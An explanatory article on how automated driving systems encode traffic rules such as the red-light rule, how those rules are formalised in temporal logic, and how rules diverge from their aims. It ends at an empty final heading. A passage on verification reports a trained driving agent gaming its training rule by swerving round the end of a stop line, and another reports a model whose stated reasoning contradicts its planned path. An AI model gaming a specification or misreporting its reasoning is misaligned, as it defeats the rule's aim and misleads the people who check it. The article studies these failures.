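# Rule-following AI systems, the aims behind their rules, and why legal compliance is hard to verify

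## Rules, objectives and aims in an automated driving system

A rule-following AI system acts on instructions that require or forbid a behaviour in a described situation. A hospital infusion pump blocks any dose rate above a limit that the pharmacy has entered. Bank monitoring software reports every cash deposit above a legal threshold. A customer-service chatbot gives no medical advice because its operator prohibited it in the prompt. People had reasons for these rules, such as preventing overdoses or catching money launderers, but the software can apply the rules without containing those reasons.

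Problems arise when people rely on the aim behind a rule but the system contains only the rule. A passenger in a driverless car expects it to avoid collisions and obey the law. Its engineers may have programmed many narrower instructions, such as "stop at a red light", without programming either of those general aims. Automated driving is the best-documented case of this problem because its rules are public law and because developers and regulators publish a good deal about how the vehicles work and fail.

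SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels by who is responsible for what. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary, for example by braking if the system misses a red light. At Level 4, the system performs the whole driving task without a human driver, but only within stated limits on roads, speeds and weather. The standards call these operating conditions the system's "operational design domain". The truck developer Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* listed public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, speed limits up to 75 mph and light to medium rain, and Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. The levels do not measure how skilled a system is. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence that the carmaker assembled for European approval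 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature, states that the feature handles city streets but remains Level 2 because the driver must supervise it.

### One approach to a red light

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. For an automated car travelling at 50 km/h, approaching a red light at a junction involves all four.

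An automated driving system starts with perception. In Waymo's robotaxis, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures the scene in three dimensions with laser pulses, and radar tracks speeds through rain, fog and dust. Many systems also carry a detailed map that shows which of several lights governs the car's lane and where the stop line is, both of which are hard to tell from an image.

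Situation interpretation turns these measurements into a description, for example that the light for this lane is red, the line is 80 metres ahead and a van is in between. It also includes predicting what other road users will do next, such as that the van will probably brake and a pedestrian at the kerb will probably cross.

The planner then chooses a path and a speed. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s² stops the car in about 48 metres, so with no van ahead it could continue for about 30 metres before braking. Control converts the planned speeds into brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second, and if the light turns green halfway through, the next plan is different.

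A car that runs a red light may have failed at any of these stages. Aurora's *AI Transparency* says the company's engineers ask whether the system missed the signal, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver (for instance, by expecting an approaching car to run its own red light) or made a wrong decision from correct information. Only a wrong decision points to the red-light rule itself, because even a perfectly written rule can't prevent the error if the camera reports a green light.

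Newer designs separate the stages less sharply. An end-to-end model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path, with no hand-built interfaces in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. One component fuses the sensor data for fast reactions, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) interprets rare scenes, and a third component predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. Waymo trains these parts together but keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements in the middle, partly so that other software can check the result.

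### Rule, objective, aim and implicit goal

"When the light for your lane is red, do not cross the stop line" is a *rule*. It specifies a situation and a behaviour, and anyone with a video of the junction could judge whether a car followed it.

An *objective* is a quantity that the system, or the procedure that trains it, maximises or minimises. A planner's objective might be a penalty that adds up seconds of delay, harsh braking and distance from the centre of the lane. The planner compares thousands of possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

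The *aim* is what people want the rule to achieve. A red light is meant to keep crossing streams of traffic from colliding and to give each a turn. If engineers add a penalty for predicted collisions to the system's objective, the objective includes part of that aim. Otherwise, the aim exists only in the minds of the people who made the rule.

An *implicit goal* is an aim that people expect the system to meet, although nobody has encoded it as a rule or an objective. Obeying the law is the standard example. A car may have rules for red lights, speed limits and stop signs but no representation of the law in general, so a statute that nobody encoded has no effect on how it drives.

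A simple controller can stop a car at red lights using three inputs: the colour of the light, the distance to the stop line and the car's speed. It brakes when the light is red and the distance to the line has shrunk to the car's braking distance. If the inputs are accurate and the brakes work, the car stops at every light that turns red while it still has room to stop. The controller has no variable for other vehicles, pedestrians or statutes, so it brakes the same way at an empty desert junction as it does with a lorry close behind.

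Working software is not far from this. Autoware is an open-source driving system, and Autoware's *Traffic Light* documents the module that handles signals. The module takes the relevant light and its stop line from the map, picks the most reliable reading of the colour, and sets a stop point unless the reading is green or a matching arrow. A red reading must persist for a short time before it counts, which prevents the car from dithering when the reading flickers. If the cameras have never found the light that the map lists, the module treats this as a signal to pass. (A driver who knew that a light was there and could not see it would probably slow down.)

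Yellow lights are the difficult case because the car may be unable either to cross before red or to stop in time with ordinary braking. A car travelling at speed *v*, at distance *d* from the line, can cross before red if *d* ≤ *vT*, where *T* is the length of the yellow phase. It can stop in time if *d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is the hardest ordinary deceleration. This ignores the limit that Autoware also applies to jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes). Whenever *v* is greater than 2*aT*, there are distances at which the car can do neither. With *a* = 3 m/s² and *T* = 3 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second can cross from at most 60 metres away and stop from at least 67, so at 63 metres it can do neither. In this "dilemma zone" the module makes an emergency stop and relaxes its limits on deceleration and jerk.

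According to the documentation, the designers did this to observe the traffic regulation. The module implements the regulation only as an instruction to brake harder, and no step of the documented algorithm checks whether anyone is following closely. Autoware's designers handle other situations in other modules, which the *Behavior Velocity Planner* loads as separate plug-ins.

### Four ways to encode a rule

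Autoware's module is an *if-then instruction*, the easiest form to find. Its condition is in the source code and its thresholds are in a list of parameters, but part of the rule is in the map. Autoware's *Category Traffic Light* requires the mapmaker to link each stretch of lane to its light and stop line. The module runs only where the map gives the lane a light, so a missing link disables the rule there. Driver assistance also uses if-then instructions. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a Model S follows another car through a green light without asking the driver to confirm, provided that it is not in a turning lane and detects the driver's hands on the wheel.

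A *hard constraint* works by exclusion. The planner still looks for the cheapest path, but only among paths that satisfy the rule:

minimise *J*(path), subject to: the front of the car stays behind the line while the light is red.

Here *J* is the cost. No saving of time, however large, can justify a crossing. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora builds this into its trucks. One part of the software proposes many manoeuvres and another ranks them. Simple requirements, such as that a truck can physically drive the path, limit what the first part can propose, and more complex ones are applied during ranking. Aurora calls its fixed requirements "invariants". To find a rule of this kind, one reads the constraint and then the definitions of its terms. As Bagnell points out, engineers can only write "don't depart the roadway" if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway.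 A stop-line constraint likewise depends on what the software classifies as "red" and as "the line".

A *penalty in a cost function* gives the violation a price. The cost might be

*J* = delay in seconds + discomfort + 10 × (1 if the car crosses on red, otherwise 0).

With these numbers, and if comfort is equal, the planner waits at a red light that would delay it by eight seconds but runs one that would delay it by twelve. To predict this, a reader has to compare the weight, here 10, with the other terms.

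Engineers can also apply the penalty during training only. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained small networks in a simulator where many copies of one network drive among each other. An agent earned 0.25 for each waypoint it reached and lost between 0 and 1 for crossing a red stop line. The researchers set that penalty at random for each agent and gave it to the network as an input, so a single network learned to drive both carefully and recklessly. The training in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) is harsher, because an agent that runs a red light stops on the spot and becomes an obstacle for the rest. In both cases the rule is written in the training code, and the finished network retains only its effects. Reading the reward shows what the training encouraged, which may differ from what the network does.

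The last form is a *habit learned from recorded driving*. Engineers train a network to reproduce what human drivers did, and since human drivers mostly stop at red lights, the network mostly does too, even though nobody writes the rule down. The network also learns to follow rules only as closely as people do. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of stop signs, which people commonly roll through, so developers who rely on imitation end up adding code to enforce a full stop.

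Researchers can look for a learned habit in the recordings, in the system's behaviour, or inside the network, where recent work relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the internal activity of the first as a long list of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each matches something a person can name. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited camera images in pairs and found features in a simple driving model that respond systematically to the state of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, suppressed features that they had linked to errors. Traffic-light compliance was among the measures that improved, which is fair evidence that such features influence the driving. But a feature that responds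 to red lights only detects them. A rule would also require a dependable connection from that feature to the brakes in every situation, and neither experiment establishes one.

Some driving models write out their reasoning in words before they plan, but that reasoning may not show which rule the plan follows. In one test scene in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a model correctly stayed stopped at a red light with pedestrians nearby. When the researchers perturbed its input, the model still wrote that the car should stay stopped because of the light, but it planned a path that moved the car.

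### What developers combine

Most of the developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe systems that combine learned components with explicitly programmed ones. Aurora encodes clear rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants, and its system learns the rest from expert drivers. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) pairs learned components with a written model of core safety principles "that don't need to be learned". In the NVIDIA software that Mercedes-Benz is introducing in its CLA, an end-to-end network does the core driving, and NVIDIA says a parallel "classical" stack adds guardrails.

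Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties. In the car, a separate layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, although it looks like a hard constraint and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". Waymo does not name any particular law in its description. An outsider looking for the red-light rule in a Waymo car would therefore know which component to examine but not what form the rule takes inside it.

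Tesla's system relies most on learned habit. In its European filing, Tesla describes the handling of traffic rules and signals as one of the "natural emergent properties" of imitating good human drivers, and calls this approach incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulation. One of the exemptions it requests would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. Its evidence on traffic lights therefore comes from observed driving. On fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025, the system passed 33,178 of 34,024 traffic-light tests, or 97.5 per cent, where a pass means that the safety driver did not need to intervene. Tesla counts none of the 846 failures as safety-critical. The pass rate is useful, but it does not show what the network responds to or how it would behave at a junction unlike those on the routes.

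Urmson, who runs Tesla's competitor Aurora, predicted in 2024 that any system sold as end-to-end would in practice need explicit rules somewhere. The accounts from Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA fit that prediction, but Tesla's account of its own system does not. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's use of a vision-language model closely resembles the way Tesla describes its system.

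### Verification and validation

In engineering, *verification* checks whether a finished system meets its specification, the explicit statement of what it must do. *Validation* checks whether the specification, and the system built to it, serve the intended aim.

Sisask and colleagues came across a case where verification and validation give different answers. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured stop line across the lane that enters the junction, and an agent is penalised if its outline touches the line while the line is red. They then tested their networks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own scoring, and inspected 110 red-light violations by one network. In about 16 per cent of these, the car swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the stop line and entered the junction on red. Those drives pass verification against the training rule,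 since the car never touched a red line, but they fail validation badly because traffic lights exist in large part to prevent cars from entering a junction on red, as these did from the wrong side of the road.

Extending the line across the whole road would close the loophole, but cars lawfully leaving the junction on that side would then cross a red line too. The loophole also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Gigaflow, the earlier system whose method the researchers followed, ran very few red lights even though, as far as they could tell, it modelled lights in much the same way.

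Validation needs evidence about the aim itself. Aurora, for instance, re-created in simulation the fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. Although Aurora tested its own product in its own simulator, the test addressed whether people would have been hit, which cannot be determined by counting stop-line crossings.

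The other 84 per cent or so of the violations in the Tartu study occurred because the training rule and CARLA's rule defined running a red light differently. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. The training rule counted only contact with a red line, so it did not treat this as an offence. CARLA did, because the car was not yet fully inside the junction when the light turned red.

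## Writing the red-light rule so that a machine can check it

The researchers and CARLA's developers had turned the same English phrase into different code. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, forces whoever writes a rule to make such choices explicit. A first version of the red-light rule is:

G((red and before) → (before W not red))

A program checks this formula against a *trace*, a series of snapshots of a drive, perhaps ten per second. In every snapshot, *red* is either true or false, and so is *before*, which means the car's front bumper has not reached the stop line. The arrow means "if … then". G, for "globally", means that the part in brackets holds in every snapshot. W is the "weak until". *before W not red* is true if the car stays before the line until the first snapshot in which the light is not red, or until the end of the trace if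 the light never changes. The whole formula means that whenever the light is red and the car is before the line, the car stays there until the light stops being red.

The ordinary "until", written U, would also require the light to change eventually, so a car at a light stuck on red would break the rule however long it waited.

A car that is already past the line when the light turns red satisfies the formula, because "red and before" is never true of it. This matches the training rule, but CARLA's scoring would need a different formula. The formula also doesn't require a car to stop, so a car complies if it creeps towards the line throughout the red phase or turns off into a side street.

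### What the sentence leaves out

Many junctions have separate lights for traffic going left, straight on and right, so *red* has to mean that the light for this car's direction is red. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote German junction law in metric temporal logic, a version that can also state durations. Their red-light rule has a branch for each direction, which amounts to replacing *red* with

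(left and red-left) or (straight and red-straight) or (right and red-right)

The rule now depends on where the car is going. A planner knows this from its route, and someone checking a recording can see it from the path the car later took.

To check *before*, a machine needs the line's position and a way to detect that the car has passed it. In the German rule, a car counts as passing the line if the line is less than 1 metre ahead in one snapshot and no longer ahead in the next. With ten snapshots a second, a car doing more than 36 km/h can go from over a metre before the line to beyond it between snapshots, so this test alone could miss it. The rule also forbids the car to be on the junction's own stretch of lane while the red light applies to the car, which should catch most of the cases the first test misses.

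Other versions do require the car to stop, so they need a speed below which it counts as stopped. Manas and Paschke's *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023) requires a car at a junction with a red light to be moving slower than 0.1 m/s, with the stop line no more than 1 metre ahead. A car still braking 20 metres away meets neither condition, so whether it breaks the rule, read literally, depends on how close a car must be to count as "at" the junction. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), a tool for testing driving software against Chinese traffic law, sets the threshold at 0.5 km/h and gives a car close to the line on red three time steps to get below it. The formula doesn't specify where the car must stop, so a car that stops just past the line in time complies.

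These thresholds determine which drivers count as offenders. For stop signs, Maierhofer and colleagues required vehicles to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90 per cent of the vehicles in recordings from two German junctions complied, and the others mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line. The 90 per cent figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed one. The rule is an if-then statement, which is true whenever its condition is false, so those vehicles complied automatically.

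Turning on red is an exception to the rule itself. In Germany a green-arrow sign lets drivers turn right on red after stopping, which adds a term to the condition:

G((red and before and not (right and arrow)) → (before W not red))

The new term frees right-turning cars at such a sign completely, although they still have to stop first. Restoring that duty takes a second formula:

G((red and right and arrow and crossing) → O stopped-at-line)

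O means "at least once before now". The published German rules cover these turns in a separate priority rule, which, as printed, requires the car to give way but not to stop.

Chinese law lets cars turn right on red if they do not get in anyone's way. In *LawBreaker*, Sun and colleagues turn this permission into a duty. Their formula says that if nobody with priority is ahead, a right-turning car near the line must be moving within two time steps. Temporal logic has operators for what must happen but none for "may", so a permission has to be written as an exemption from some prohibition, or it becomes a duty. They treat green lights the same way, and recorded a breach of the law when Baidu's Apollo driving software stood still at a green light in their simulator, although the article only says that vehicles "are allowed to pass".

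A police officer's signal overrides the light in both directions, and this changes the formula in two places. Suppose that a car has been waiting at a red light for ten seconds when an officer waves it through. Adding "and no officer" to the condition does not free the car, because the obligation began before the officer signalled and lasts until the light changes. The exception has to end the waiting as well as prevent it from starting. The simplest way is to define

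wait = officer-says-stop or (no officer signalling and red)

and then to put *wait* wherever *red* stood:

G((wait and before) → (before W not wait))

The formula is hardly longer than the original, but the system now has to recognise police officers and interpret their gestures. Maierhofer and colleagues state that their rules do not cover police signals.

It also matters where a rule places an exception, such as the one for emergency vehicles. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, put exceptions in the "if" part, so that the rule does not apply when the exception does. Manas and Paschke put theirs in the "then" part, so that at a red light the car must be stopped at the line, or have a priority vehicle behind it and cross. They tested this on a scene in which the car crosses the line to let an emergency vehicle past, and on an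 altered scene in which the car stays put and the emergency vehicle hits it. They count the second scene as a violation. As printed, though, the formula is true of that car as long as it stands at the line, because the first alternative still holds. The formula permits the car to make way, but requiring it to do so would take a further rule.

Lights also fail. Under the German rules, drivers ignore a light that is switched off and instead follow traffic signs or give way to traffic from the right. This works if the system can distinguish a light that is off from one that its cameras have missed. A light stuck on red is worse, because the formula keeps the car waiting for ever. A designer can treat any light that has been red for, say, five minutes as broken, but would have to choose that limit, since "stop at a red light" doesn't include one.

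### Scoring a near miss

A pass-or-fail check gives the same result for a car that stops with its bumper 20 centimetres over the line as for one that crosses at full speed. When Maierhofer and colleagues applied their red-light rule to simulated traffic, about 18 per cent of the vehicles broke it, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

Graded satisfaction replaces true and false with a number, usually called *robustness*. Each comparison becomes a margin, which for *before* is the distance in metres from the bumper to the line, positive on the near side and negative on the far side. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, "not" reverses the sign, and G takes the lowest score in the whole trace. *Red* is either true or false, so it counts as plus or minus infinity and drops out of the result.

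Under these definitions, a car that stops 0.4 metres before the line scores +0.4, and one that stops 0.2 metres beyond it scores −0.2. To turn robustness into a violation metric, where zero means full compliance, we replace positive scores with zero and remove the minus sign from negative ones, so the first car scores 0 and the second 0.2. Sun and colleagues give the example of a drive that peaks at 85 km/h under a limit of 80, which breaks the rule by 5. They use such scores to search for test scenarios in which software breaks the law, because they can compare how close different scenarios came to a violation.

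A better score does not always mean better driving. A car that stops 30 metres short of the line scores +30 and holds up everyone behind it. Negative scores can mislead too. Suppose a car is 0.1 metres before the line when the light turns red and drives straight across the junction. An if-then statement is true if its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so each of these gets a score and the statement takes the higher one. The condition "red and before" was true by only 0.1 metres, so the car scores −0.1, which is better than the −0.2 for the car that stopped just over the line. Robustness measures the smallest change that would have made the drive comply, not how dangerous the drive was.

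Rules that use "and" to join a distance condition with a speed condition raise another problem, because evaluating them requires comparing, for example, 0.4 metres with 3 km/h. The designer must convert both to a common scale, and the conversion determines which shortfall counts for more.

### A yellow light at 70 km/h

The red-light formula has no term for yellow. Under German law, drivers must stop for a yellow light if they can, which brings back the dilemma zone. Reaction time makes the zone longer. Suppose that a car is travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), that half a second passes before its brakes act, that ordinary braking is 3 m/s², and that the light stays yellow for 3 seconds:

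distance needed to stop = 19.4 × 0.5 + 19.4² / (2 × 3) ≈ 73 metres

distance covered before red = 19.4 × 3 ≈ 58 metres

A car that is 50 metres away when the light changes can carry on, and one that is 80 metres away can stop. A car that is 65 metres away can do neither, so the designer has to decide which limit to give up.

One option is to brake harder. Stopping from 65 metres requires about 3.4 m/s², which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if someone is following closely. Maierhofer and colleagues choose this option, with a rule that a car must stop for yellow whenever it can do so at 4 m/s² or less. At that rate the car in the example needs 57 metres, just under the 58 it can cover before red, so the zone disappears. But the limit is fixed, so on an icy road, where the tyres may not be able to deliver 4 m/s², the rule could require a stop that the car cannot make.

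A second choice is to keep going and enter about a third of a second after the light turns red, which breaks the red-light rule. Accelerating avoids that, but the car would cross the line at about 89 km/h. The designer could also have the car approach more slowly. The zone vanishes when

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*T* − *t*)

where *a* is the ordinary braking rate, *T* the length of the yellow phase and *t* the reaction time. Here that gives 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, so the car would have to slow down for every green light on a 70 km/h road in case it changed. A yellow phase of 3.7 seconds would solve the problem too, but the road authority sets that, not the car's designer.

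Whatever the choice, the formula has to express it correctly. The German rule forbids crossing on yellow under the condition *can-stop S not yellow*. S means "since", so the condition is that the car has been able to stop ever since the light was last not yellow. A car that could have stopped but keeps its speed soon comes too close to do so. The condition is then false, and with the usual meaning of S the formula no longer forbids the crossing, which is presumably not what its designers intended. Testing the car's ability to stop only once, when the light changes, avoids the loophole:

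G((turns-yellow and before and can-stop) → (before W green))

The yellow rule in *LawBreaker* uses a fixed distance instead. A car within 3.5 units of the line (presumably metres) must come almost to a standstill within three time steps, whatever its speed. A car braking at 3 m/s² can stop in 3.5 metres only if it is going slower than about 16 km/h. A car 30 metres away might have plenty of room to stop, but the rule doesn't require it to start braking. The rule still exposed some poor driving. In one simulated test, Apollo had already reached the line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated and crossed on red.

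### Translating traffic law in bulk

The red-light rule is one of the simplest of the hundreds of provisions in a national traffic code. Small teams have written most of the published formulas by hand. Maierhofer and colleagues extract a rule from the legal sources, make it concrete and define its terms before writing the formula. They draw on the German traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) had already covered motorways, and also drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Esterle and colleagues separate *codification* (writing the rule as a formula) from *concretisation* (deciding what each term in it refers to). Nearly all the thresholds in the red-light rule come from concretisation.

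This work is slow, and its coverage is uneven. The German junction paper presents five rules and leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and buses. Sun and colleagues found 60 rules in China's traffic regulations that bear on a driverless car. They wrote 57 of them as formulas but could test only 24, mainly because the simulator lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow lights. One of the three they could not write requires drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff. The researchers had to choose a meaning for the vague rules among the 57, such as one that lets drivers pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety".

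Small changes in wording can alter a rule as it is formalised. The British Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) paraphrases this as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. A formula that followed the paraphrase literally would let a car drive through without stopping whenever there was already a safe gap.

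*Structured English* is meant to be easier for lawyers and programmers to share. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) rewrite each rule under the headings IF, EXCEPT, THEN and ELSE, convert it into Boolean logic (statements joined by "and", "or" and "not") and draw it as a flow diagram. They used the method to assess three cars with driver assistance against 23 British road rules. The seat-belt rule begins: IF the occupant is an adult or an older child, EXCEPT where no belt is fitted. A red-light rule would fit the same headings, but the requirement to wait would be lost because Boolean logic describes a single moment and has no "until".

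Their seat-belt example also contains the kind of mistakes that a formal version is supposed to prevent. The structured rule omits the Highway Code's exemptions for people with medical certificates and for some delivery drivers. In the rule for children aged three and over, an "and" in the structured English became an "or" in the Boolean version, so the rule also applies to younger children. For a two-year-old in a taxi with no child seat, one printed equation allows the child to travel unrestrained and another requires an adult belt.

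Language models make the same kind of mistake. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, collected 50 traffic rules, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention, and had several models translate them into metric temporal logic. GPT-4 translated 72.9 per cent correctly when its prompt included two examples with step-by-step reasoning, and 43.8 per cent when the examples had no reasoning. All of its formulas were grammatical, so a program that checks only grammar would have accepted the wrong ones. The most common error was a wrong logical connective. For example, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or", since no car is at both. The researchers had made the task easier by replacing vague phrases by hand, such as changing "under control" to a speed below the limit.

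In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues left the vague phrases in. They gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules from German court decisions about solid white lines and asked it to translate them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. With one prompt, the model worked through four stages: identify who must do what, describe the scene, map it to logic and write the code. It translated 15 rules correctly. With a prompt containing 19 worked examples, it translated 12 correctly from plain language and 11 from structured English. Manas and colleagues had expected structured English to help. It did not help here, though a difference of one rule in twenty means little.

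The model tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in notion of time. It wrote conditions such as *safe distance* without a number, and it did not reliably settle which of two conflicting rules takes priority. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, and newer models would probably get more of the connectives right. But they still could not find the number for a safe distance in the text, because the law does not contain one.

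### Finding the laws that apply

Another approach leaves the law in words and looks up the relevant provisions for each situation. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that retrieves rules, safety guidelines and past cases from a regional database as the car drives. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), by Jian, Yu and colleagues, reports the largest test of this approach among recent studies.

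The researchers divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions. They also built a tree of 227 tags for describing traffic scenes, such as "T-intersection". In the first step, a language model with 8 billion parameters assigns tags to each provision, using a short learned prompt for each tag. Compared with the researchers' own labels, the model had a precision of 0.763 (roughly a quarter of the tags it assigned were wrong) and a recall of 0.953 (it missed about 5 per cent of the right ones). Without the learned prompts, the same model had similar recall but a precision of only 0.193. For instance, it tended to label any provision that mentioned traffic lights as being about intersections.

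These figures measure how well the model labelled provisions, not how often a car would receive the right law. The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has *all* of the provision's tags, so a superfluous tag can make it miss a law that applies. For example, if a provision on traffic lights is wrongly tagged "intersection", a car at a pedestrian light between junctions will not retrieve it. A missing tag makes the system apply the law too widely. Superfluous tags lower the model's precision, which is its weaker figure, so a system that relies on the model's own labels risks missing laws.

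In the second step, the model turns the retrieved provisions into requirements, such as slowing down in a work zone or not overtaking a car that is signalling left. Jian and colleagues tested the model on a Chinese collection of 5,897 recorded scenarios. They cut these into 104,608 segments and merged the segments with identical tags, which left 896 distinct combinations. For each combination, they compared the model's requirements with a reference answer they had written by hand. They report an accuracy of 0.733 for things a car must do and 0.772 for things it must not do. The best competing methods scored 0.364 and 0.390, so the reported gains of 36.9 and 38.2 per cent are percentage points.

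"Accuracy" here means overlap of single words between the model's text and the reference. Suppose the reference is "stop before the line when the light is red". The answer "stop beyond the line when the light is red" shares eight of its nine words and scores 0.89, although a car that followed it would break the law. "Do not enter the junction on a red signal" is a fair paraphrase and scores 0.22. The researchers also report overlap of word pairs (0.592 and 0.675) and a measure that compares meanings using a language model (0.590 and 0.695). The meaning-based measure gives paraphrases more credit, but neither measure shows that a requirement is legally correct, that the list is complete or that a planner could act on it. A list that omits only the duty to stop could still score well. The reference answers are also one team's reading of the law.

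The field trial is better evidence, because it tested driving instead of wording. Jian and colleagues installed the system as an onboard monitor, software that checks a car's driving against rules in real time, in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85 per cent crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. According to the researchers, experts confirmed all the monitor's results. This supports the monitor's reports of violations, but the paper gives no separate count of any it missed. The rates are also weak evidence of how often cars in commercial service break these rules, because they come from these scenarios and from systems entered by research institutions.

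## Where a rule and its aim come apart

An onboard monitor can report that a car crossed a lane marking without showing whether the crossing did any harm. A car can keep or break a rule, and either way it can serve or miss the rule's aim. For a red light, that gives four combinations:

| | Aim served | Aim missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule kept** | The car waits at a red light on a clear road. | The car enters the junction on green, into a jaywalker's path. |
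| **Rule broken** | The car edges past a red light so that an ambulance can get through. | The car runs a red light into cross traffic. |

Checking the rule alone separates the top row from the bottom row. It passes the car that endangered the jaywalker, and it fails both the car that made way for the ambulance and the car that drove into cross traffic. Counting collisions comes closer to separating the columns, but a driver who runs a red light without looking may avoid a collision by luck. A fair judgement therefore has to consider the risk as well as the outcome.

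The waiting car protected nobody if no one was coming, because it could have driven on without causing a collision.

### Why rules cover too much and too little

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explains such mismatches by treating rules as generalisations. Lawmakers want only responsible people to drive, for example, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. Age predicts responsibility often enough to be useful, but not always. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it bars responsible fifteen-year-olds, and *under-inclusive* because it lets reckless adults drive. In the same way, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, lets in a bear.

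The red-light rule is over-inclusive at an empty junction and under-inclusive when a jaywalker steps in front of a car that has a green light. DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's book on the subject that Schauer does not consider such rules defective. Any rule that picks out situations by a few general features will give the wrong result in some cases, and even one that seems to fit perfectly may fail in a case that nobody imagined.

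When a rule is under-inclusive, a car can compensate by being more careful than the rule requires. For example, braking for a jaywalker on green is normally lawful. Compensating for an over-inclusive rule means breaking it, so arguments about justified rule-breaking are nearly all about over-inclusion.

Schauer's account depends on how a decision-maker treats the mismatch between a rule and its purpose. One who treats the rule as a rule of thumb follows the purpose whenever the two disagree. Another treats the rule as a reason in itself, even where it gives the wrong result. Schauer calls a generalisation treated in this second way "entrenched", and only entrenched generalisations are rules in his sense. A hard constraint in a planner entrenches a rule completely. Schauer also describes a compromise, which he thinks American law mostly follows, in which decision-makers obey the rule unless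 a quick look reveals a very strong reason not to. Under an ordinary penalty in a cost function, by contrast, a few extra seconds of delay can be enough to justify breaking the rule.

He also distinguishes the purpose of a single rule from the full range of reasons for acting. A red light is meant to keep crossing traffic apart. A car that edges past one to make way for an ambulance at best leaves that purpose unharmed, but it serves the wider aim of saving lives.

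### Why follow a rule that gives the wrong answer

People often defend rules on the grounds that they make behaviour predictable. Schauer accepts this argument but thinks that writers overstate it, and he relies more on the fact that decision-makers are fallible. Following a rule faithfully produces some bad results, but so does letting people depart from it whenever they think best, because they sometimes misjudge. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand decisions and allowing departures leads to ten, following the rule is better, even though each of the six looks avoidable on its own. The comparison also has to include how much harm each mistake does, and Schauer doesn't claim that it always favours rules.

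Schauer's other argument is that applying a rule and revising it are different powers, which a society may give to different people. A police officer may conclude, perhaps correctly, that secretly recording a suspect without a court order would do more good than harm, but Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer decide this. Rules can thus encourage modesty in those who apply them, who may overrate their own judgement.

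This leads to what Schauer calls the "asymmetry of authority". It can be rational for a driver to run a red light when convinced that this is best, and equally rational for a lawmaker to prevent drivers from acting on such convictions, since some convictions will be wrong. Lawmakers have to rely on punishment, reward and education to get people to obey. Alexander argues in *The deceptive nature of rules* that rules work best when people understand them in a way that is "not quite true". Engineers don't need these methods, because a hard constraint works without persuading the system to obey. But it also removes the option, which a human driver has, of disobeying when the rule produces an absurd result.

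### The semantic gap

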